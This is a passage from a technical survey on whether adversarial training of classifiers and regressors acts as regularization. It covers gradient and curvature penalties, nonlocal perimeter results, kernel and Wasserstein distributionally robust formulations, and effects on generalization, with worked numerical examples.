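Since this penalty doesn't use the label, it is a regularization term even under the strict definition of Kukačka and colleagues.

### Cross-entropy

Most adversarial training maximizes the cross-entropy, which is not a norm of the score change. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the target, so u depends on the loss and the label, not only on the Jacobian. Roth and colleagues show that PGD still consists of forward and backward passes with this u. They also show that if the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) is sharpened until it picks a single class, then for an attack aimed at a chosen class, u raises that class's score and lowers the score of the currently predicted class. This describes what PGD does with cross-entropy, but it isn't an equivalence theorem.

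The two penalties can differ greatly on the same example. For instance, a network with two classes whose scores are 3x₁ and x₂ has a J with spectral norm 3 everywhere. If the first class is correct and has predicted probability P, the input gradient of the cross-entropy has Euclidean length √10 × (1 − P), which is 1.58 at P = 0.5 but only 0.03 at P = 0.99. The first-order penalty from cross-entropy therefore almost vanishes when the network confidently predicts the correct class, while a penalty on the spectral norm stays the same.

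*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) suggests that the loss gradient is the better guide to damage. In its experiment on networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations, the damage from actual attacks followed the gradient, Jᵀ times the current error, more closely than it followed the operator norm, especially at small radii. The operator norm measures how far the output can move in any direction, including directions that hardly raise the loss.

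Roth and colleagues argue that one reason input-gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training protect poorly against iterative attacks is that a single backward pass poorly approximates the direction that the Jacobian of the class scores stretches most. That is right if the attack maximizes the change in scores. But if a network has two classes and is linear throughout the perturbation ball, the input gradient of the cross-entropy already points in the worst direction, so any failure of a one-step defense must come from nonlinearity. With more classes, the worst direction can also change as one rival class overtakes another.

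### Tests on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues tested the correspondence on a seven-layer convolutional network and on WRN-28-10, a much larger residual network. They compared clean training, adversarial training with PGD, a penalty on the Jacobian's operator norm at each training input, and a global penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. They tuned the penalties to give about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training. For Euclidean perturbations on the smaller network, clean accuracy was 83.6% with adversarial training, 84.6% with the local penalty, 81.5% with the global penalty and 93.5% with clean training.

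The attacks ran for 10 steps over a range of radii. The accuracy curves for adversarial training and the local penalty nearly coincided on both architectures, well above those for clean training. At 200 test images, both methods also reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, and adversarial perturbations pointed largely along the directions it stretched most. The outputs of both networks stayed close to their linear approximations throughout the training radius, unlike those of the clean-trained network.

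The adversarial training in these experiments used cross-entropy and steps of a fifth of the radius, so it wasn't the procedure in the theorem. The agreement therefore supports an approximate correspondence in behavior beyond what Roth and colleagues prove, but it doesn't show that the objectives are equal.

The global penalty gave almost no robustness, although it reduced clean accuracy just as much. It sums the squared spectral norms of the layers, and so targets the loose global bound on the network's slope. Increasing the number of power iterations per update from one to ten made no difference. Roth and colleagues' explanation is that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat around the images of each class and changes steeply in the empty space between classes. A global penalty discourages those steep transitions, while a local penalty discourages steepness only near the data. Consistent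 with this, adversarial training and the local penalty enlarged the linear regions around test images but had no effect around random points in the input space.

Roth, Nowozin and colleagues had already drawn this contrast between weight penalties and gradient penalties in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018). They add that a gradient penalty, like adversarial training and unlike weight decay, doesn't depend on how the function is parameterized.

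These tests predate the routine use of AutoAttack, and ten steps of PGD can overstate robustness by different amounts for different training methods. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin et al., 2019) gives an example on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 8/255. Under the weakest of three attacks, an adversarially trained network kept 56.8% accuracy and a network trained with an explicit penalty kept 54.2%. Under the strongest attack, the network trained with the penalty did better, with 51.1% against 48.8%. Curves that coincide under a ten-step attack might also separate under a stronger one.

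### Where the approximation breaks

The neuron f(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 1) shows that the first-order penalty can miss an attack completely. Let the loss be absolute error, the target 0, the input x = 0.95 and the radius 0.1. The input lies below the kink at 1, so the output, loss and input gradient are all 0, and so is the first-order penalty. But the adversary can move the input to 1.05, where the output is 0.1, so the worst-case loss is 0.1.

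The formula can also overestimate the increase in error. At x = 1.05 with a target of 1, the output is 0.1 and the error is 0.9. The input gradient has size 2, so the formula predicts that moving the input down by 0.1 raises the error by 0.2. The error actually rises by only 0.1, to 1, because the input passes the kink, below which the output stays at 0.

At x = 0.95 the formula is exact for any radius up to 0.05, the distance to the kink. If the inputs were spread evenly around the kink with density ρ and all had a target of 0, the average increase that the formula misses would be ρε², the same order as for a smooth loss. But a finite training set isn't spread evenly, and training moves the kinks. The penalty at x = 0.95 is zero whether the kink lies at 0.96 or at 100, so minimizing it there does nothing to move a nearby kink away. In a simple case of gradient masking, a gradient attack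 that starts exactly at x = 0.95 also gets a zero gradient and stays there.

In a deep ReLU network, each linear region ends where some ReLU switches on or off. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, found that these boundaries tended to move away from the training inputs during training, but that balls around training inputs still tended to contain more linear regions than balls around arbitrary points. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that if the decision boundary predicted by the local linear function is closer than the edge of the region, the distance to that boundary is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Otherwise, the nearest one may lie outside the region, where the local Jacobian no longer describes the network.

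Roth and colleagues argue that the correspondence should still hold approximately when the ball crosses many boundaries, as long as the Jacobian changes little. They leave a proof to future work, because the effect of crossing a boundary depends on which ReLUs are active and on the exact weights.

A smooth but curved loss raises a similar problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, model the loss around an input as quadratic and bound the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the label. Let c be the increase in loss needed to change the label, G the length of the input gradient and ν the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The perturbation must have a length of at least

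(G/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

If G = c = 1 and the loss is linear, the distance is 1. If the loss instead has curvature ν = 4, the bound on the distance falls to 0.5. A penalty on the gradient alone would treat the two losses identically, because their gradients are the same. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples raised the average alignment between these directions from 0.43 to 0.90 (1 is perfect).

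*SORA* (2026), a method for adversarial training with less computation, replaces the linear model of the loss with a quadratic one for this reason. It cites as evidence that accuracy under one-step attacks can change smoothly but not monotonically as the radius grows. If the loss were linear throughout the ball, a longer step along the gradient's sign could only increase the loss.

### Whether training creates the linearity

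Roth and colleagues justify using their theorem at ordinary radii by showing that adversarially trained networks are nearly linear around the data. One can object that this is circular, because the penalty describes adversarial training accurately only for networks that adversarial training has already made nearly linear. It therefore doesn't explain how training acts on a network that isn't nearly linear yet.

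The measurements support the premise of this objection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a clean-trained network and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. Before this, a one-step attack at radius 4/255 left 38.0% accuracy, while 20 steps of PGD left 0.2%. The linear approximation had missed almost all the damage. Afterwards, the corresponding figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so one step did nearly as much damage as twenty. The curvature of the loss, measured as the change in the input gradient over a finite distance, had fallen sharply. (The finite distance matters because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's scores are zero except at the kinks.)

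During training, Qin and colleagues computed, for each input, the largest gap γ between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere in the ball. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, γ was around 10 when the inner maximization used one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. A network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so a gap of 10 makes the linear approximation useless, while a gap of 0.1 is modest. Because they measured γ during training and not only on the finished network, their results weaken the objection for multi-step PGD. But the results also show that the approximation's accuracy depends on the attack used in training, so we cannot assume it in advance.

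A better reply is to include the departure from linearity in the penalty. By the definition of γ,

worst-case loss ≤ ℓ(θ; x, y) + ε‖g‖* + γ

for any network, linear or not. Adversarial training can lower its loss by reducing the gradient, γ or the clean loss. On this account, the near-linearity of the trained network is part of the effect of training and not an assumption behind it. The cost is that the equality becomes an upper bound.

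A small γ even makes the gradient term redundant. If the loss at x is small and the loss is nearly linear in the ball, the slope can't be steep, because moving down it would make the loss negative, and cross-entropy is never negative. Specifically, ε‖g‖* is at most ℓ + γ, so the worst-case loss is at most 2(ℓ + γ). Qin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under their own approximations. They find that penalizing γ alone works in practice, though adding the gradient term helps on some datasets.

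Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. They trained networks on clean images with a penalty on changes in the input gradient, without using adversarial examples in the loss. On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack with radius 8/255, a small residual network trained this way had 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training and 0.0% after clean training without the penalty. For a larger network, the figures were 41.4%, 45.8% and 0.0%. Reducing curvature therefore produced most of the robustness of adversarial training against this attack.

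The linearity also appears when training penalizes only the gradient. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares an adversarially trained network to one trained with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Both had normalized curvature more than a thousand times lower than a clean-trained network, with the adversarially trained network slightly more curved than the penalized one. So PGD training is not the only way to produce near-linear networks, which makes it less likely that the match between the two methods is an artifact of the attack.

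The remaining curvature still affects the size of the penalty. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the loss is typically not convex around the inputs early in training but becomes so later, including in standard ReLU networks. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so the first-order penalty is then too small, as it was for the logistic loss.

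## Exact equivalences that reach nonlinear models

A penalty on the input gradient matches adversarial training only as the perturbation radius goes to zero. Some results for nonlinear models are exact at ordinary radii, but each changes the problem. One group replaces the usual training loss with the error rate and allows any classifier. Another perturbs a fixed set of features computed from the input, and another limits the average perturbation over the dataset instead of each example's perturbation.

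### Data near the decision boundary

A classifier with two classes divides the input space into a region A, where it predicts class +1, and the rest, where it predicts class −1. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so its average is the error rate. An input that the classifier gets wrong stays wrong under attack, because the adversary can leave it alone. An input that it gets right becomes an error exactly when some point within the radius lies on the other side of the boundary. Therefore

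robust error = clean error + share of inputs classified correctly but closer than ε to the other region

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, write the last term as ε · Perε(A), where

Perε(A) = (1/ε) · [ P(class −1, x outside A, closer than ε to A) + P(class +1, x inside A, closer than ε to the outside of A) ]

This quantity is called a nonlocal perimeter. In two dimensions, a strip of width ε along the boundary has an area of about ε times the boundary's length. Dividing the probability in the strip by ε therefore gives approximately the boundary's length, weighted by the density of the data there. The perimeter is large for a short boundary through many examples and zero for a long one through empty space. The equality holds for every region A, every way of measuring distance and every data distribution, including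 a finite training set.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two terms trade off. Let class −1 be uniform on [−3, 0] and class +1 uniform on [0, 1], with both classes equally likely and ε = 0.2. The classifier predicts +1 above a threshold.

| Threshold | Clean error | Correct but near the boundary, class −1 | Correct but near the boundary, class +1 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
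| −0.1 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| −0.2 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.067 |
| −0.3 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.083 |

A threshold of 0 makes no clean errors, so its robust error of 0.133 comes entirely from the boundary term. At −0.2, the robust error is 0.067, half from clean errors and half from the boundary term. Class +1 is three times as dense as class −1, so moving the threshold left removes class +1 inputs from the strip three times as fast as it adds clean errors. At −0.2, no class +1 inputs are left in the strip, so moving the threshold further only adds errors.

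No classifier of any other shape does better. We can pair each class −1 input at −a, for a between 0 and 0.4, with the class +1 input at (0.4 − a)/3. The two are less than 0.4 apart, so their midpoint is within 0.2 of both, and any prediction there is wrong for one of them. These pairs match equal amounts of probability from each class, 0.067 in total, so the robust error is at least 0.067.

The same construction works for a classifier that outputs a score u(x) between 0, for class −1, and 1, for class +1. The adversarial total variation is

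TVε(u) = (1/ε) · average over the data of [ (highest u in the ball) − u(x) for class −1, or u(x) − (lowest u in the ball) for class +1 ]

With absolute error as the loss, the adversarial loss equals the clean loss plus ε · TVε(u). If u takes only the values 0 and 1, TVε(u) is the perimeter of the region where u is 1. For other scores, Bungert and colleagues show that it equals the perimeter of the region where u is at least t, averaged over all levels t from 0 to 1. They also show that minimizing the adversarial loss over all such scores is a convex problem, and that thresholding any solution at a level gives an optimal region.

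### Whether the perimeter result is more than an identity

To prove the equality, Bungert and colleagues subtract the clean error from the robust error and name the difference. The equation alone is therefore a special case of the identity that holds for every model and loss. It is informative because they also prove properties of the difference that do not hold for an arbitrary difference between two losses.

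Removing small islands from a classifier's decision region never raises its robust error. Let A be the region where the classifier predicts +1, and remove every point that isn't inside some ball of radius ε contained in A. A class +1 input is robustly correct only if the whole ε-ball around it lies in A, so removing these points can't make any such input lose its robustness. The removed points could only cause errors on class −1 inputs within ε of them. Clean training may produce a tiny island around one mislabeled example, but that island doesn't lower the robust error.

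With Euclidean distance, they also prove that for every positive ε, some optimal region for adversarial error has a smooth boundary, even when no optimal region for clean error does. This is a recognizable form of regularization, although it restricts the classifier's shape rather than its parameters.

If there is empty space between the classes, many boundaries have the lowest possible clean error. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the robust solutions approach one with the smallest perimeter among these boundaries as ε goes to zero. Bungert and Schmitt note in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) that when the class densities are continuous, this limiting perimeter weights each piece of the boundary by the sum of the two densities there.

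### From error rates to cross-entropy

The equality holds for any region, including the decision region of any two-class network, however it was trained. But results about optimal regions don't automatically apply to trained networks, because a particular network can represent only some regions, training may not find the best of these, and the convexity is in the score u, not in the network's parameters.

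The change of loss matters more. Suppose a network gives a class −1 input a 0.1 probability of being class +1, and an attack raises this to 0.3. The prediction is still correct, so the input adds nothing to the boundary term, but its cross-entropy rises from 0.105 to 0.357. Adversarial training with cross-entropy therefore also affects inputs that do not contribute to the perimeter.

For two classes, the increase from 0.105 to 0.357 still has an exact form, the integral of 1/(1 − t) over the levels t from 0.1 to 0.3 that the attack crossed. For a class +1 input, the weight on level t is 1/t instead. The worst-case increase in cross-entropy thus adds up the data near every level of the network's output, not only near 0.5, where the prediction changes. Absolute error gives every level a weight of 1, which is why it produces the plain total variation. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to levels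 where the network is confident and wrong.

Bungert and Schmitt take a step toward networks by studying the total variation of continuous scores. They show that its value doesn't change if the adversary may choose a random perturbation for each input, as long as none exceeds ε. From the random perturbations that do the most damage, they derive the subgradients of the total variation, which replace gradients where a function has kinks. They note that using the gradient at the worst perturbed input as the gradient of the adversarial loss requires the worst perturbation to be unique. They consider this assumption too strong for most real applications, although practitioners usually ignore this requirement.

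### Kernel methods with perturbed features

A kernel method gets a nonlinear function from a linear model. It maps each input x to a fixed list of features φ(x), which may be infinitely long, and predicts with a weighted sum of them, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. Training chooses only the weights. The kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ gives the inner product of two feature lists without computing the features. The norm ‖f‖H is the Euclidean norm of the weights.

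Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary add any vector d of length at most δ to φ(x). This changes the prediction by ⟨f, d⟩, which is at most δ‖f‖H and reaches that value when d points along f. The worst-case squared loss is therefore

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖H)²

This is the formula for a linear model under a Euclidean attack, with features in place of inputs. It is exact at every δ, even though f can be highly nonlinear in x.

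As in the linear case, expanding the square produces a cross term, so the method isn't quite kernel ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖f‖H² to the squared error. Ribeiro and colleagues solve it by repeating a weighted kernel ridge regression. Writing rᵢ for the residual of example i, each round gives the example a weight of 1 + δ‖f‖H/|rᵢ| and uses the ridge strength

δ² + δ · (average |rᵢ|) / ‖f‖H

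Noisier data leave larger residuals, which automatically raise the ridge strength, whereas ordinary kernel ridge regression needs a strength tuned to the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove error bounds for a radius δ proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, without assuming a known noise level. The rates are similar to those of kernel ridge regression with a known noise level. In their experiments, this default radius often did about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated strength.

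The feature adversary is stronger than an adversary who can only change the input. Moving x to x + Δ moves the features by φ(x + Δ) − φ(x). If this vector has length at most δ, it is one of the perturbations that the feature adversary could have chosen, so the feature-space loss is an upper bound on the loss under that input attack. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the vector has length at most δ when

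‖Δ‖ ≤ √( (1/γ) · log(2/(2 − δ²)) )

With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound covers input perturbations of length up to 0.07. (Ribeiro and colleagues list this radius with δ in place of δ², which would make it about three times too large here.)

The upper bound can be very loose because most vectors d don't correspond to any change in the input. Take f(x) = exp(−x²), which has a norm of 1 under this kernel. At x = 3 the function is almost flat, and moving the input by 0.07 raises it by about 0.00006. The feature adversary can raise it by 0.1 there and at every other input, because δ‖f‖H doesn't depend on x. A weight penalty on a ReLU neuron has the same defect.

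The exact formula also requires fixed features. A deep network predicts with a weighted sum of features in its last layer, but it learns those features. If an adversary perturbed them by up to δ, training could multiply the features by ten and divide the last layer's weights by ten. The network would compute the same function and be just as vulnerable to changes in the input, but the perturbation of the features would change the weighted sum only a tenth as much.

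### An average budget for the adversary

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst average loss over a set of data distributions close to the training data. It treats a training set of n examples as a distribution with probability 1/n on each example. The adversary can move this probability to other inputs, and can send part of an example's share far away while leaving the rest in place. Giving label changes an infinite transport cost keeps the labels fixed.

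The Wasserstein distance measures how far the adversary has moved the data. Type 1 limits the average distance, weighted by probability mass, to r. Type 2 limits the root-mean-square distance, which gives long moves more weight. Type ∞ limits the largest distance, and for a finite training set this is ordinary adversarial training.

The ReLU neuron f(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 1), with absolute loss and a target of 0, shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the worst-case increase in loss for a limit of 0.1 when all the training data are at one input.

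| What the limit of 0.1 applies to | Increase, data at x = 0 | Increase, data at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance (type 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Root-mean-square distance (type 2) | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Largest distance (adversarial training) | 0 | 0.2 |

With a type-1 limit of 0.1 on the average distance moved, the adversary can move 0.01% of the probability from x = 0 to x = 1,000. The loss there is 1,998, so the average loss rises by 0.1998. Moving less probability farther brings the increase arbitrarily close to 0.2. This bound is 0.1 times the neuron's steepest slope, and it is the same wherever the data lie. A penalty on the parameters alone can therefore equal the adversarial term for this neuron when the limit applies only to the average distance, but not when it applies to each example's distance.

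Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, prove when this works in general. Suppose that the line from any training input to any other point on the graph of the loss has a slope of at most L. Suppose also that each training input has a point at least r away at which the slope comes as close to L as one likes. Then the worst-case loss with a type-1 limit is exactly

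clean loss + rL

To see why, let z be such a point for a training input, at distance D from it. If we move a fraction r/D of the input's probability to z, the average distance moved is r and the gain is about (r/D) · LD = rL. The first condition rules out any larger gain.

The second condition fails when the loss stops growing. Chu and colleagues give an example in which the loss is 0 below −1, rises linearly to 1 at an input of 1, and stays there. For a training input at 0, the penalty is exactly r/2 up to r = 1, after which the loss can't rise. For a training input at −3, it is r/4, because the best move covers a distance of 4 and raises the loss by 1. The penalty therefore depends on the data as well as the function. Real inputs can also be bounded, as pixel values are. If the neuron's inputs had to lie in [0, 3], the increase at x = 0 would fall from 0.2 to 0.133.

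For types above 1, the far-off moves become too expensive when the radius is small, and the result comes back to the input gradient g. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the leading term as

r · ( average of ‖g‖*^q )^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for type p

and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) also describes the gradient penalty as an asymptotically exact approximation of the worst-case loss. For adversarial training, q is 1 and the formula is the average gradient norm from the first-order expansion. If four examples have gradient norms of 0, 0, 0 and 2, the penalty is 0.5r for adversarial training but r for type 2, because the adversary can spend the whole budget on the steep example.

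### Which losses give an exact norm penalty

For affine models (linear functions plus a constant), the exact cases have been fully listed for several kinds of penalty. With a type-1 limit of r, the worst-case loss for any convex loss with a bounded slope equals the clean loss plus r times the loss's steepest slope times the dual norm of the weights. This covers hinge loss and logistic loss, although neither has a fixed norm penalty under ordinary adversarial training. For example, at a margin of 2, a per-example attack that lowers the margin by 0.6 doesn't change the hinge loss, but an adversary with a type-1 limit of the same size can raise the average loss by 0.6 by moving a small part of the data far enough.

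Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study which convex losses give the clean loss plus a fixed multiple of the norm for every dataset and radius. They prove that for any type above 1, including type ∞, only a straight line or an absolute value can do so, possibly shifted or rescaled. Type ∞ is adversarial training, so this explains why the hinge, logistic and squared losses failed the earlier test. Absolute error is essentially the only convex loss in common use that passes.

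They also consider losses raised to the power p under a type-p limit. The exact result is then

( (average clean loss)^(1/p) + r‖w‖* )^p

The equation holds for four base losses: the positive part of x − m, its mirror image, the absolute error minus a tolerance, cut off at zero, and the absolute error plus a positive constant. For whole numbers p above 1, these four and their multiples are provably the only nonnegative convex losses with a bounded slope that satisfy it.

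This result covers squared error, with p = 2. The type-2 adversary moves badly fitted examples farther than well-fitted ones, as in the matrix result of Bertsimas and Copenhaver. Since minimizing a square is the same as minimizing the quantity inside it, the type-2 problem is equivalent to minimizing the root-mean-square error plus a norm penalty. With max-norm distances, this penalized problem is the square-root Lasso.

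The radius need not represent an attack. Wu and colleagues choose it so that, with high probability, the worst-case training loss is an upper bound on the loss on new data. They show that for affine models with bounded weights, a radius of order 1/√N is enough for N examples, up to a logarithmic factor and a small remainder. Making the set of distributions large enough to contain the true one would also give such a bound, but in d dimensions this needs a radius of order N^(−1/d). Ignoring constants, for 50,000 color images with 3,072 input values each, N^(−1/d) is 0.996 and 1/√N is 0.0045.

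A radius chosen for generalization shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, as it does in the kernel method. A radius chosen to defend against an attack depends on what the attacker can do, so more data doesn't reduce it. The same formula can serve either purpose, but an argument for the shrinking radius doesn't justify the fixed one.

### Why the bounds are loose for networks

For nonlinear models, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, connect the three quantities with inequalities. For a loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope anywhere,

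adversarial loss at radius r ≤ worst-case loss with a type-1 limit of r ≤ clean loss + r · (Lipschitz constant of the loss)

The first inequality holds because an adversary with an average budget can choose to move every example by at most r. The second becomes an equality when the loss is convex in the input, but the loss of a deep network generally is not, even when it is convex in the network's output.

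Cranko and colleagues bound the gap in the second inequality by comparing the loss with its convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. If the envelope is nearly as steep as the loss and close to it at the data, the gap is small. But if the loss is bounded and inputs can be arbitrarily large, the envelope is flat. The bound on the gap is then as large as the penalty, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the penalty is entirely slack.

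The first inequality can also be loose, as with the neuron at x = 0, where the two sides are 0 and 0.2. As Roth and colleagues argued about global penalties, a classifier may be steepest in the empty space between classes. An adversary who can move each image by only 8/255 may never reach that space, but one whose budget limits only the average movement can send a little of the data there. The global constant can therefore be the right penalty against the second adversary and still badly overstate the damage from ordinary attacks.

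Chu and colleagues' bounds show a related effect on the training data. If each training input satisfies their two conditions with its own constant Lᵢ, the worst-case loss with a type-1 limit lies between the clean loss plus r times the average Lᵢ and the clean loss plus r times the largest Lᵢ. For example, if 99 inputs have a constant of 0.1 and one has a constant of 10, then at r = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.02 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper bound.

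In practice, the Lipschitz constant is another source of looseness. Computing it exactly for a network is NP-hard, as Cranko and colleagues note, so methods often use an upper bound such as the product of the layers' spectral norms. This bound can be far too large even for a trivial function. A ReLU network can compute f(x) = x as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), using two weight matrices that each have a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. Ten such blocks in a row still compute f(x) = x, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 1,024.

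Cranko and colleagues report a simulation in which the bounds look tight. They drew 100 classifiers with random coefficients and Gaussian kernels centered on images of handwritten digits. For all 100, the adversarial loss under PGD was close to the clean loss plus the Lipschitz penalty. But the classifiers were not trained to separate classes, so nothing in their construction would make them flat near the data and steep elsewhere. The result is encouraging for kernel methods but is weak evidence about trained deep networks.

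## The view that it controls capacity and improves generalization

The equivalences so far compare training objectives, but people also call adversarial training regularization because of its effect on the trained network, regardless of its objective. On this view, adversarial training limits what a network can fit, as do weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The network is then less able to memorize accidental features of the training set, so it makes fewer errors on new data.

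According to Wen and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that training on adversarial examples regularizes a network by enlarging its training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave early evidence of regularization when they reported that adversarial training lowered the clean test error of an MNIST network that already used dropout.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, describe adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss and weight decay as rescaling it. In a linear classifier with given weights, for example, an attack subtracts the same amount from every margin, whereas shrinking the weights multiplies every margin by the same factor. They prefer weight decay, which stayed stable over a broader range of settings and reduced every generalization error they considered, while adversarial training tended to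 worsen the model's other vulnerabilities.

Adversarial training can lower test error under attack, or narrow the gap between training and test error, while raising test error on clean inputs. "Better generalization" is therefore ambiguous unless it is tied to one of these measures.

### Linear regression with scarce and plentiful data

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates the clean test error of adversarially trained linear models. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables, the targets are a linear function of them plus noise, and the loss is squared error. The adversary can move each training input a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The results hold in the limit where the numbers of examples and parameters grow in a fixed ratio.

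When there are fewer examples than parameters, a small or moderate radius lowers the clean test error. With somewhat more examples than parameters, it still helps, but less. At ten examples per parameter, the clean error barely changes near ε = 0 and then rises as ε grows.

Whether shrinking the coefficients lowers the test error depends on the number of examples per parameter. Suppose the noise contributes 1 to the test error, and a model that always predicts zero has an error of 2. With nine examples for every ten parameters, many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly. The one with the smallest norm also fits the noise, so its test error is about 10.1, and almost any shrinkage helps. With ten examples per parameter, clean training has an error of about 1.11, which leaves little to gain. With unlimited data, that error falls to 1, and the formula from Javanmard and colleagues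 implies that adversarial training at ε = 0.5 shrinks the coefficients to 52% of their true values and raises the clean error to 1.23.

The clean-trained model in this comparison has no penalty. Ridge regression with a well-chosen strength would also repair the fit at nine examples per ten parameters, so the result shows that adversarial training can substitute for a penalty when data are scarce, but not that it works better than one. The harm persists with plentiful data because the radius stays the same as the number of examples grows.

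Another result from the same analysis fits the idea of limited capacity more directly. Clean test error peaks when the model has about one parameter per example, where it can only just fit the training set. A larger radius moves the peak toward more parameters per example, as if each parameter added less ability to fit.

### A problem in which the robust function is more complicated

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, constructed a regression problem with the opposite pattern, in which adversarial training hurts when data are scarce and helps when they are plentiful. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie a distance ε < 1/2 to either side of one. The target is the nearest whole number plus noise, so the true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. The adversary can move an input among the three points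 on its step, which doesn't change the true value. An accurate and robust predictor therefore exists, and the model, a cubic spline, can represent it. The training problem is convex, so a failure to find the minimum can't explain the results.

In a small sample, nearly all the inputs are whole numbers, and clean training fits them with a straight line. Adversarial training must also fit both edges of each step, so it produces a staircase over the steps in the sample. This staircase extrapolates badly. If the sample contains only steps 0 to 4, the line correctly predicts about 7 at an input of 7, but the staircase predicts about 4 because it is nearly flat at its last step.

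Raghunathan and colleagues simulated both methods over a range of sample sizes and tuned a smoothness penalty separately for each. On small samples, adversarial training had the higher clean test error. The difference shrank as the sample grew, and eventually adversarial training had the lower error, because it had learned the right values for the rare inputs beside the whole numbers even where the sample contained none of them.

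Capacity control doesn't explain why adversarial training increased the clean error on small samples. The spline's complexity is its roughness, measured by the integral of its squared second derivative. At every sample size, the adversarially trained spline was rougher than the clean-trained one. Adversarial training increased the error here by selecting a more complex function.

In a variant where the target is the same at every step, the robust function is a flat line. Adversarial training had lower clean error than standard training at every sample size, because requiring equal predictions across a step averages out some of the noise. Without noise in the targets, it neither helps nor hurts.

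The two analyses reach different conclusions about small samples because shrinking a linear function's coefficients makes it both less sensitive and simpler, whereas the spline must become more complicated to be less sensitive within each step. They differ about large samples because the true staircase is already robust, while the true linear function is not the best predictor under attack.

### Handwritten digits and small photographs

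Raghunathan and colleagues found both outcomes on images. On MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network on subsets ranging from 120 images to the full 60,000, using PGD with a max-norm radius of 0.3. Adversarial training lowered clean test error, most on the smallest subsets and hardly at all on the full dataset. An earlier report had found that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy on MNIST. They attribute that result to training that had not converged, and saw no reduction after changing how they initialized the weights. The early finding that adversarial training improves clean accuracy on MNIST therefore holds, but mostly when training data are scarce.

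On CIFAR-10 the effect is reversed. The table gives the accuracies that they report for the full dataset.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, training images | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Under attack, training images | — | 100% |
| Under attack, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

The adversarially trained network classified every training image correctly, even under attack, so adversarial training didn't stop it from fitting the training labels. The gap between training and test accuracy on clean images also grew, from 4.8 to 12.7 percentage points.

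Scarce data may still explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, down to a fortieth of the images, at perturbation radii from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in clean error between adversarial and clean training narrowed as the subsets grew, as it had in the staircase problem. They extrapolate that the gap would close with enough data.

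They also cite robust self-training, which uses a clean-trained classifier to label a large set of unlabeled images and then trains adversarially on all the images. This raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 62.5%. The extra images may not account for the whole gain, because the experiment also used a modified form of adversarial training. Clean accuracy was still 5.5 points lower than with clean training.

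Extrapolating to a gap of zero is risky in general, because more data can also widen the gap. *More Data Can Expand The Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) shows this and reports experiments in which it happens in linear regression. The gap also widens in the linear example above, where adversarial training starts with lower clean error than standard training but ends with higher error, 1.23 against 1.

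### Margins, singular values and confidence

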